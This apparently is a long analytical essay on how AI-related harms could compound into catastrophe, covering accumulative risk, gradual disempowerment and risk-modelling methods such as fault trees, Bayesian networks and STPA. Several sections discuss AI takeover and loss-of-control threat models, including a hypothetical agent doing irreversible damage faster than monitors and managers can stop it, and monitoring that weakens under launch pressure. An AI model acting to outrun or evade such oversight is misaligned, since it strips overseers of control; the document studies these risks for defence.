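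**Looser coupling** makes one system less dependent on another from moment to moment. A battery lets a control network keep running through a power cut, and Korkali and colleagues recommend the same cheap measure for traffic lights on important roads. The home batteries in the earlier example could start charging at random times over an hour, which would spread out the jump in demand, though some households would pay a slightly worse price. Cutting connections altogether may do more harm than good, because operators also use them to stop a cascade. In Korkali and colleagues' more realistic simulations, the safest grid was the one with the most links to its control network.

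Looser coupling also gives more time for repairs. In *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2016) modelled two interdependent networks in which crews repaired failed nodes next to the part that still worked. If the chance of repairing each of these nodes was above a critical level, the cascade stopped and the whole system recovered; otherwise the system collapsed.

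Software companies can loosen coupling by releasing an update to a few customers first and watching for problems. The wait has to be long enough, and the early users varied enough, to expose a hidden fault. Microsoft's fix had been spreading since the summer before its defect caused a global outage. But waiting is dangerous when the update closes a security hole. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so once the first customers have the update, those without it are easier to attack.

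## Could linked harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Several writers argue that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe through many smaller harms, none of which would be enough alone. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI causes many moderate harms, such as lost jobs, disinformation and cyberattacks.
2. The harms reinforce one another.
3. Together they weaken the institutions that would normally respond, such as governments, courts and emergency services.
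4. A shock hits the weakened institutions, or a slow drift continues that they would once have corrected.
5. The damage passes a point beyond which they can no longer stop it.
6. Nobody manages to repair it afterwards, however long they have.

Without the last step, the loss is not permanent, so the result is a disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

### Three versions of the argument

The most modest version treats AI as an existential risk factor, Ord's term for a condition that raises the total existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed that effects of AI that were already visible made catastrophes from other known sources more likely. This would not require AI to match human abilities. For example, a sense of rivalry over AI could make governments less willing to cooperate, divert money from addressing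 other dangers and raise the chance of armed conflict.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worried that technology companies were gaining power over the governments that regulate them. In 2021 Australia proposed making online platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement.

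This version of the argument doesn't require an account of how AI itself could end humanity's prospects, because a nuclear war or a pandemic would do that. But AI can raise some risks without raising the total. If it added half a percentage point to the risk from war and cut the risk from pandemics by a full point, humanity would be safer overall. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expected AI to help reduce existential risks as well as add to them, and did not try to estimate its net effect.

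In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the stronger claim that smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this *accumulative* existential risk and contrasts it with *decisive* existential risk, the possibility of one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. A decisive catastrophe starts with one system that quickly affects almost everything, whereas an accumulative one starts with many systems, spreads through particular groups of institutions and worsens unevenly, with partial recoveries on the way.

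Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fakes have left people unsure what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People distrust official information, governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

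An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from the story how much the accumulated harms contributed. A clearer example of accumulative risk would be a shock that a healthy society would survive but a weakened one would not.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden shock, as people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state a little at a time. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people mainly because the systems cannot run without people, and less because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers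 who will follow orders. If AI provides the work, the tax revenue and the policing, a government can neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself.

Losses in each system then cause further losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them automate more. A remedy in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but their income then comes from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

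| Version | What AI does | How the catastrophe happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a risk factor | Makes other dangers more likely | A war, pandemic or other known danger | Depends on that danger |
| Accumulative risk | Weakens society through many harms | A shock that society can no longer absorb | Irreversible collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replaces people in systems that used to need them | A slow drift, with no single event | Permanent loss of control, and possibly extinction |

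### Six steps and a shared weakness

If the six steps are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all six happen is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence even for the last step, the failure to recover.

Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world's governments distrust one another so deeply that they cannot act together. With this weakness, each step is 90 per cent likely. Without it, each is 40 per cent likely. Every step still has a 50 per cent chance on average, because 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. But the chance of all six is now

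0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11,

or 11 per cent, about seven times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the cases in which governments have the weakness. If the first five steps have already happened, the weakness is very probably present, and the chance of the last step is 87 per cent.

Two people could therefore agree on the chance of each step but give estimates for the whole chain that differ by a factor of seven. Fixing the weakness would lower the average chance of each step only from 50 to 40 per cent, but would lower the chance of all six happening from 11 to 0.4 per cent.

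Shared strengths also affect the risk. If governments were trusted, well staffed and used to working together, each step might have only a 10 per cent chance, making the chance of all six one in a million. If governments had these strengths half the time, and each step was independently 50 per cent likely the rest of the time, the chance of all six would be 0.8 per cent, half the original figure.

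These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Finding out whether the steps share a weakness also requires evidence.

### The harms and the links between them

The strongest evidence is for the claim that AI causes moderate harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite 2018 and 2019 reports by the AI Now Institute, which found that governments in many countries were expanding AI surveillance despite public concern. But some of the harms in the literature have less to do with AI. Kasirzadeh mentions the use of Pegasus spyware against Polish civil society groups, but breaking into a phone does not require AI.

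There is less evidence that the harms reinforce one another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow if AI put much of the population out of work. That link is plausible, but its strength would depend on what governments did for the unemployed. Kasirzadeh suggests a loop in which governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

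Kulveit and colleagues give a historical example of power in one system being used to gain influence in others. For decades the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and banned smoking in public places, so the example also shows how a harm can provoke a response that reduces it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička makes a general objection of this kind. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as onlookers. In practice, people who lose their jobs or privacy may organise, and their protests may change the law.

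Balancing feedback can greatly reduce the total harm. Suppose each harm leads, through its links to other harms, to 0.8 of a further harm. The total is then five times the original harm. If each harm also prompts reforms that prevent 0.5 of a harm, it leads to only 0.3 of a further harm, and the total is about 1.4 times the original.

Jedlička somewhat overstates his case. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and she asks how to recognise the point at which balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. She leaves that question to future research, along with building models that could be checked against historical data. Without such models, nobody can say whether the harms from AI add up to 1.4 or five times their original size.

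### Whether institutions weaken or adapt

In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky report that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than its risks can be guarded against. This supports the claim that society is becoming more exposed, but it does not show that harms from AI have already made emergency services or governments less able to respond.

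Aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear power all developed safety standards and regulators as people learned about the dangers, which gives some reason for optimism. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this record is a good reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe, but it shows only that institutions can adapt, not that they will do so in time. A regulator can improve every year and still fall behind if the systems it oversees improve faster, and one that was inadequate to begin with can keep pace and still be inadequate.

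Much therefore depends on how quickly AI changes society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them wrote in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that transformative effects would take decades.

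The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. It argues against claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also rejects setting aside some risks as speculative.

A slow transition would help most against a sudden collapse, because it would give operators time to build backups and train staff. It may help less against gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen without a sudden jump in capabilities. If each decision to hand work to AI looks sensible at the time, spreading those decisions over 40 years may just make the loss of control harder to notice. The extra time helps only if people use it to keep or regain control.

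Wanting institutions to slow AI's effects can also conflict with wanting to reform them. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability but think many need serious reform to keep doing their job. They also ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, so that patients benefit sooner. Similar reforms elsewhere could remove some of the delays that give society time to adapt.

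They also call for more *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they describe as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could be a shared strength that lowers the chance of several steps at once. A hospital that can work without its computers, for instance, suffers less from a cyberattack and recovers sooner. But governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

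Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. She thinks decisive risks call for more central control, including international monitoring of the most advanced AI development. Monitoring would also help answer another objection she considers, that the accumulative hypothesis is too complicated to be useful. She replies that complexity is an advantage because the real world is complicated too. That is a fair reason to study the subject, but the hypothesis will remain hard to test until someone says what the monitors should expect to see if it is wrong.

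### Resistance and its limits

People have often resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI. Campaigners have gone on hunger strike, others have tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train models, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI displaces are now often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

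These examples show that the public is unlikely to stay passive, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance depends on people being needed. A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff are out. If AI can do the screenwriters' work well enough, the studio loses much less. Governments with automated surveillance and policing could also detect unrest early and suppress it without relying on human officers. The outcome may therefore depend on timing, because workers who win legal protections while employers still need them are in a much stronger position than workers who wait.

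Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička imagines a society split between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost their living to it, who treat each other as enemies. He uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the AI arrives. On this view, public anger might prevent gradual disempowerment but still lead to violent conflict. Anger at AI would be a balancing loop if it led to new labour laws, but a reinforcing loop if it led to civil war.

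The effects of AI may also differ between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger social protections, to cope better with job losses than the United States, and the Chinese state to keep tighter control over how companies use AI. If some countries kept people in charge, the loss of control would not be worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these countries would fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in places where people had the least say. To keep people in charge, a country would then have to accept being poorer and weaker, and withstand pressure from its rivals for a very long time.

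### Why survivors might or might not recover

If a cyberattack blacked out three continents and wars followed, billions of people might die without humanity coming close to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore needs to explain what would kill people in remote places who hardly use the electricity grid.

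Those who predict an irreversible collapse must also explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as happened with Covid-19.

Connectedness explains how a collapse might spread everywhere. Covid is a poor example of failing to recover, though, since trade and daily life largely resumed within a few years. A better reason to doubt recovery is that a country ruined by itself can import food, machines and expertise, but after a worldwide collapse there would be nowhere to import them from. That would slow recovery but would not by itself make it impossible.

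Even a small chance of rebuilding adds up over time. Suppose that in each generation the survivors had a 5 per cent chance of rebuilding and a 1 per cent chance of dying out. One or the other would happen after about 17 generations on average, or some 400 years, and in five cases out of six the survivors would rebuild. A collapse is permanent only if the chance of rebuilding falls almost to zero and stays there, or if extinction comes first. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

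The chance of recovery can matter as much as the chance of the disaster. If the chance of a worldwide collapse is 10 per cent and survivors would recover from 95 per cent of such collapses, the risk of a permanent collapse is 0.5 per cent. If they would recover from only half, the risk is 5 per cent. Measures such as storing seeds and technical manuals in many places could reduce this risk even if they did nothing to prevent the initial collapse.

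Sienicki and Sienicki add that this calculation leaves out the probability of permanent disempowerment without a collapse, which has to be estimated separately. The accumulative argument therefore has the least support for its last two steps. No one has identified the point at which damage from AI would become unstoppable, although models of interdependent networks show that such thresholds can exist. The claim that recovery would then fail is supported only by argument.

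### Losing control without a collapse

People might not recover from gradual disempowerment because they would also lose the means of recovering. In the past, even brutal governments needed people to grow food, collect taxes and guard prisons. Those people could refuse, and a government that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit on governments disappears once AI can do all of that work.

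Nobody can test this directly, because no society has ever run without human labour. The closest evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or similar resources and so need less tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states can become less responsive to the public. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive. Still, even the richest oil states rely on human officials and soldiers, so these cases can't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

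Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. For example, suppose consumers account for 70 per cent of spending. If the economy grows tenfold and their spending doubles, they can buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls to 14 per cent. Most of the economy would then produce things for someone or something else.

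Whether this alone would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use its resources for ends it chose. Others might accept less influence in return for long, comfortable lives. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone assessing the outcome has to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Kulveit and colleagues also think that relative disempowerment could become absolute, for example if AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

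Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice these harms and still fail to stop them, because the tools they would use to protect one system are also under pressure. For instance, voters might ask the state to protect jobs while companies that gain from automation use their growing wealth to influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms that refuse to let AI make decisions will lose business to firms that allow it.

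This reply explains why stopping the process would be hard, but it gives less reason to think the result would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking whether people could take a task back in practice, even if they have the legal right to. A tax office that has dismissed everyone who knows how to assess a return may have the legal power to switch off its AI but be unable to collect taxes without it. The result is most likely to be permanent if thousands of organisations lose the ability to work without AI at about the same time, because they could not then borrow experienced staff from one another.

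Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how far the process has gone by tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates how hard they are for people to understand. When they wrote in January 2025, labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the shift they fear had not yet appeared in that figure. A large and lasting fall would be evidence that the economy needed people less. To learn whether people could still reverse the shift, researchers would have to find out how often organisations and governments succeeded when they tried to take work back from AI.

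## Analysing hazards one at a time and as a system

Most organisations study hazards separately, giving each its own team, budget and deadline. An AI developer might have one group working on cyberattacks and another on faults in its own products. These groups' methods come largely from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They work well unless two hazards are connected or two safeguards fail for the same reason.

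### Methods for one hazard at a time

The simplest tool is a *risk register*, a list of the risks an organisation has identified. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the register should also record the assumptions behind the list, the methods used to compile it and any later changes. Managers often place each entry on a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Britain's National Risk Register uses one to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

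However, each danger has its own square, and the grid doesn't show whether one would make another more likely. Lists can also lead to double counting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists competition between developers separately from harms that competition may help to cause, so anyone who added up the entries would count some of those harms under both headings.

Engineers use a *fault tree* to work backwards from an unwanted event. Suppose a dangerous fault in an AI model harms its users. For this to happen, the model must have such a fault, and both testing before release and monitoring after release must miss it. These conditions are joined by an AND gate because all of them must hold. Where any one of several conditions would be enough, they are joined by an OR gate. Analysts can then find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that cause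 the event, and address the most likely first. They often calculate the probability at an AND gate by multiplying the probabilities below it, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event, such as the release of a faulty model, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. The probability at each later branch should depend on what happened at earlier ones. An analyst who uses ordinary failure rates instead is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the safeguards fail independently.

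In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and list how each part could fail, why, and what would follow. In an extended version, they also rank the failures by severity and likelihood. FMEA is a good way to catch a weak component early, but because analysts consider failures one at a time, they can miss an accident that requires two failures.

Some of these methods do account for combinations of failures. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and event trees together to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Four years later, equipment failures and human errors interacted in the accident at Three Mile Island. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review by researchers mostly at the non-profit SaferAI,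 write that older analyses had struggled to predict such a sequence. Those analyses tested a plant against a fixed list of severe accidents, whereas the new methods were well suited to modelling how failures combine. A fault tree can include many factors, but only those the analyst thinks of.

### Two safeguards with a shared cause

Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 uses. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. The power cut happens once in 1,000 uses, and each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own about 0.9 per cent of the time. The chance that both fail is then about

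0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or once in about 925 uses. That is some 11 times as often as before, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as it was, and nobody could detect the difference by testing either one alone.

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. The table assumes that a power cut would also disable a third safeguard.

| Arrangement | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with the shared cause |
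|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Two safeguards, each failing half as often | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Three safeguards | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two safeguards, with the shared cause removed | – | 1 in 12,300 |

The third safeguard makes joint failure hardly any rarer, though a buyer who assumes the safeguards fail independently would expect it to become 100 times rarer. A backup power supply would make joint failure 13 times rarer, even though power cuts cause only a tenth of each safeguard's failures.

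An analyst can include the power cut in a fault tree by drawing it as an event under both safeguards. The power cut then forms a minimal cut set by itself and goes to the top of the list of things to fix. Fault trees can handle common causes well in this way, but the analyst has to look for them, and an engineering drawing will show a shared power supply but not a shared reluctance to delay a product launch.

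### A loop diagram for testing and monitoring

An AI developer might test each model before release and monitor it afterwards. Pressure to release quickly could weaken both safeguards by shortening the tests and moving monitoring staff to the next launch.

A *causal loop diagram* is a map of such influences. An arrow carries a plus sign if more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign if it leads to less. To find out what kind of loop the arrows form, the analyst counts the minus signs. An even number makes the loop reinforcing and an odd number makes it balancing. The developer's situation might contain these three loops:

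| Path | Minus signs | Kind of loop |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure (−) testing (−) faults released (+) repair work (+) pressure | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Pressure (−) testing (−) faults released (+) incidents noticed (−) pressure | 3 | Balancing |
| Pressure (−) monitoring (+) incidents noticed (−) pressure | 2 | Reinforcing |

In the top row, hurried tests miss more faults, and the time spent repairing them makes the next model late. In the middle row, managers who see a run of incidents give the teams more time. In the bottom row, pressure weakens monitoring, so staff notice fewer incidents and managers see less reason to slow down.

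Monitoring therefore both catches faults and gives managers information that might persuade them to ease the pressure. A developer that cuts monitoring weakens its only balancing loop, and its record may seem to improve for a while. A fault tree for the same accident would include both safeguards but miss this effect, because a fault tree has no path from the harm back to its causes.

The diagram has no numbers, though, so it doesn't show which loop is strongest, or whether pressure will settle down or keep rising. Kilian's own example, which links race dynamics, conflict, disinformation and trust, has the same limitation. Each arrow has a plus or minus sign but no strength. The example contains two reinforcing loops, one that damages public information and another that widens inequalities of power.

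### The same example as a Bayesian network

In a *Bayesian network*, probabilities take the place of the signs. Each node is an event or condition, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In this example, pressure has an arrow to testing and another to monitoring. Suppose pressure is high for one release in five, and the safeguards miss dangerous faults at these invented rates:

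| Pressure | Share of releases | Testing misses a fault | Monitoring misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Normal | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All releases | 100% | 12% | 20% | 5.2% |

The safeguards fail independently within each of the top two rows, but not across all releases. Someone who knew only the average failure rates would multiply 12 per cent by 20 per cent and get 2.4 per cent, less than half the true figure.

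The developer can also use the network to update its estimates after an event. Once it finds that testing missed a fault, the probability that the release was hurried rises from 20 to 67 per cent, and the probability that monitoring will also miss the fault rises from 20 to 43 per cent. So a failure in one department is a reason to check the other without waiting for a fault to appear there.

Remedies become easier to compare as well.

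| Remedy | Both safeguards miss the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Halve the faults that testing misses | 2.6% |
| Halve the faults that each safeguard misses | 1.3% |
| Keep monitoring at its normal standard under pressure | 1.2% |
| Remove the pressure | 0.5% |

Protecting monitoring from the pressure does slightly more good than making both safeguards twice as effective. The developer might do this by giving the monitoring team its own budget and a manager who is not responsible for launches. The loop diagram suggested that monitoring mattered more than it seemed to, and the network quantifies part of that effect.

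A Bayesian network captures only part of the system because its arrows can't form a loop, so it leaves out the effect of incidents on later pressure. Analysts can include this effect by drawing a copy of the network for each month, with January's incidents affecting February's pressure, but they then have to supply many more probabilities. The number of probabilities also grows quickly as a node gains causes. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

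When analysts know that two failures tend to occur together but not why, they can use a *copula*, a function that joins the separate probability distributions of several risks into one joint distribution. If testing misses 12 per cent of faults and monitoring misses 20 per cent, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 12 per cent, and the choice of copula determines the figure. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for failures that spread across several AI agents, but warn that the right one can be hard to choose. Two copulas may give similar results for ordinary years but very different estimates of how often several extreme losses coincide. A copula also doesn't represent causes, so the developer could not use one to work out whether a separate monitoring team would help.

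### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they then ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Whenever the result would be a hazard, they write a rule to prevent it.

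Suppose shutting down an AI agent depends on a monitoring system that has to flag dangerous behaviour within 30 minutes and a manager who has to respond within another 30. Both meet their targets, but the agent does its damage in ten minutes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can happen even if every component in the control loop is operating properly. In this example, the analysts might write a rule that the agent must not be able to make irreversible changes faster than someone can stop it.

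*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to developing an AI system and fitting it into a larger product. The fullest application to a leading developer is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They modelled a generic company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, and based its safeguards on documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They decided against fault trees and event trees partly because these assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

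Using STPA, they found hazards much like the slow shutdown. An order to stop the agent could arrive too late because the company's procedure was slow or the warning was waiting in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one of which checks whether a published plan is complete. With it they found four responsibilities with no named holder in the public record, including the authority to pause or restrict the AI and the duty to report incidents. They also found someone with the power to expand a deployment but no one with the power to shrink it. The companies may have filled these gaps privately.

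The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. It produced the finding closest to the example of testing and monitoring. Over months, the rules on what the agent may do accumulate exceptions, staff delete alarms that never seem to catch anything, and reviewers have to check more code in the same time. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to be productive and the tedium of false alarms, so safeguards that are supposed to back each other up weaken together.

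These possibilities come from a reconstructed company, and Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occur in a real one. They chose not to rank them because they lacked data on how often each might happen. They also accept that other analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. STPA is therefore useful for finding questions for a developer to investigate, but it is a poor basis for claiming that no important hazard is left.

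### How developers model risk now

Touzet and colleagues found that AI risk modelling was still at an early stage in December 2025. Most published estimates measured what a model could do, which is at best one input to an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Researchers who described routes to harm mostly worked apart from those who estimated probabilities, and published calculations tended to leave out dependence between events. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed the interdependence of risks among the problems that specialists had not reached consensus on.

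*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reported little change that September. Most current models assume that their quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They add that a model covering only some routes to harm gives a lower bound on the risk. This can help a developer choose between remedies, but it is a weak argument that a product is safe.

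The most detailed work concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each of its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to judge when a threat has reached an intolerable level, and describes their use in AI risk management as underexplored. A network accounts only for the dependencies the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the node for pressure, the network gives the same 2.4 per cent as multiplying the averages.

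Touzet and colleagues compared five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all of them combine risk estimates with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme will not certify a vessel based on a probability, because nobody can verify that probability.

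A fixed requirement can avoid some of the guesswork about dependence. For instance, a regulator could require a developer to show that, during a launch, its monitoring catches a fault that testing missed. But AI developers have only a limited understanding of how their models work, whereas engineers can calculate how a hull or a wing will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

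The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to model risks that are "systemic" as the AI Act defines the term. Under the version reproduced as *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers recognise that they will often need methods that are at least "the state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this standard for risk modelling. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code accepts risk estimates in the form of a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Following the Code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, which the European Commission was due to begin enforcing against them in August 2026.

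Chin quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which "a systemic risk" might materialise. He also notes that "compounding or cascading" effects are among the features developers should consider when choosing which risks to assess. But the definition covers pathways to only one risk at a time. A developer could apparently satisfy it by modelling cyberattacks and biological weapons carefully but separately, without asking whether the same deadline had weakened its safeguards against both.

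### Kilian's index and simulations

Kilian wants to measure structural conditions directly. He proposes an index, similar to those that investors use for political risk, with four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | How fast AI capabilities advance and how widely AI spreads |
| Integration | How far businesses and armed forces adopt it |
| Policy | Whether safety rules and treaties are gaining or losing ground |
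| Dependence | How much people and organisations rely on it |

Much of the data already exists in Stanford's AI Index and in OECD and United Nations statistics. Experts would have to judge the rest, such as the number of press reports about military AI. Analysts would put each measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and calculate a total for a country or the world. Kilian says the index would track the forces behind risks without quantifying any particular risk.

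A total could mislead, depending on how analysts calculate it. Suppose one country scores 9 for diffusion, 9 for integration, 1 for weakness of policy and 1 for dependence, while another scores 5 on all four. Both totals are 20 if analysts add the scores. But if the factors multiply one another, as factors behind a harm often do, the products are 81 and 625, and the second country is in nearly eight times as much danger. Counting press reports can also mislead, because the count may rise when journalists become more interested in military AI, even if armies use no more of it.

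Kilian would feed the index into an *agent-based simulation*, a program in which each company or government follows its own rules and reacts to the others. Researchers run it hundreds or thousands of times to see what patterns emerge. Suppose there are five developers. The first will cut testing whatever the others do, and the second, third, fourth and fifth will do so once one, two, three and four rivals have, respectively. All five end up cutting testing. If the second developer instead waits for two rivals, only the first cuts testing. The developers are almost as willing to cut testing as before, but the number that do so falls from five to one. Neither a loop diagram nor the developers' average level of caution would have shown this.

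Kilian's paper sets out a sample index and explains how a simulation might use it, but he built neither the index nor the simulation. He warns that a model with too many agents becomes useless, and he expects a model to provide general principles, not a copy of the world. Other researchers have modelled one of the loops that interest him, the race between developers, but without an index of this kind. Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, summarised their players' behaviour with a few fixed strategies. They acknowledge that real races also involve many competitors, regulation, reputations and harm to outsiders.

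### Whether anyone can test such a map

A diagram with both reinforcing and balancing loops can explain almost any result, so it is not evidence for any particular one. If incidents at the AI developer increase, an analyst can point to the repair work that adds to the pressure, and if they decrease, the analyst can credit managers for responding.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which argues for treating AI governance as a problem of complex systems, offers a partial reply. It says that mapping is meant to find places where a small change would have a large effect, and that this does not require complete prediction. That is a sensible aim, but a test is still needed, because calling something a good place to intervene means predicting that intervening there will work.

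Analysts can make such predictions before they look at the results. In the example, the network implies that monitoring misses 43 per cent of the faults that testing has missed, and that a monitoring team free from launch pressure would miss 10 per cent. The developer could plant harmless imitation faults in its models, wait until testing had missed 100 of them, and count how many of those monitoring also missed. If the count stayed near 43 after the teams were separated, something other than launch pressure must be connecting their failures, and analysts would need to redraw the network.

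No one can test the last step to an AI catastrophe against past cases. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts check flood models against records of floods, but the disasters that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. They suggest validating each part of a model separately and checking whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change. A model that passes these checks may still be wrong, but its users will know which parts have support.

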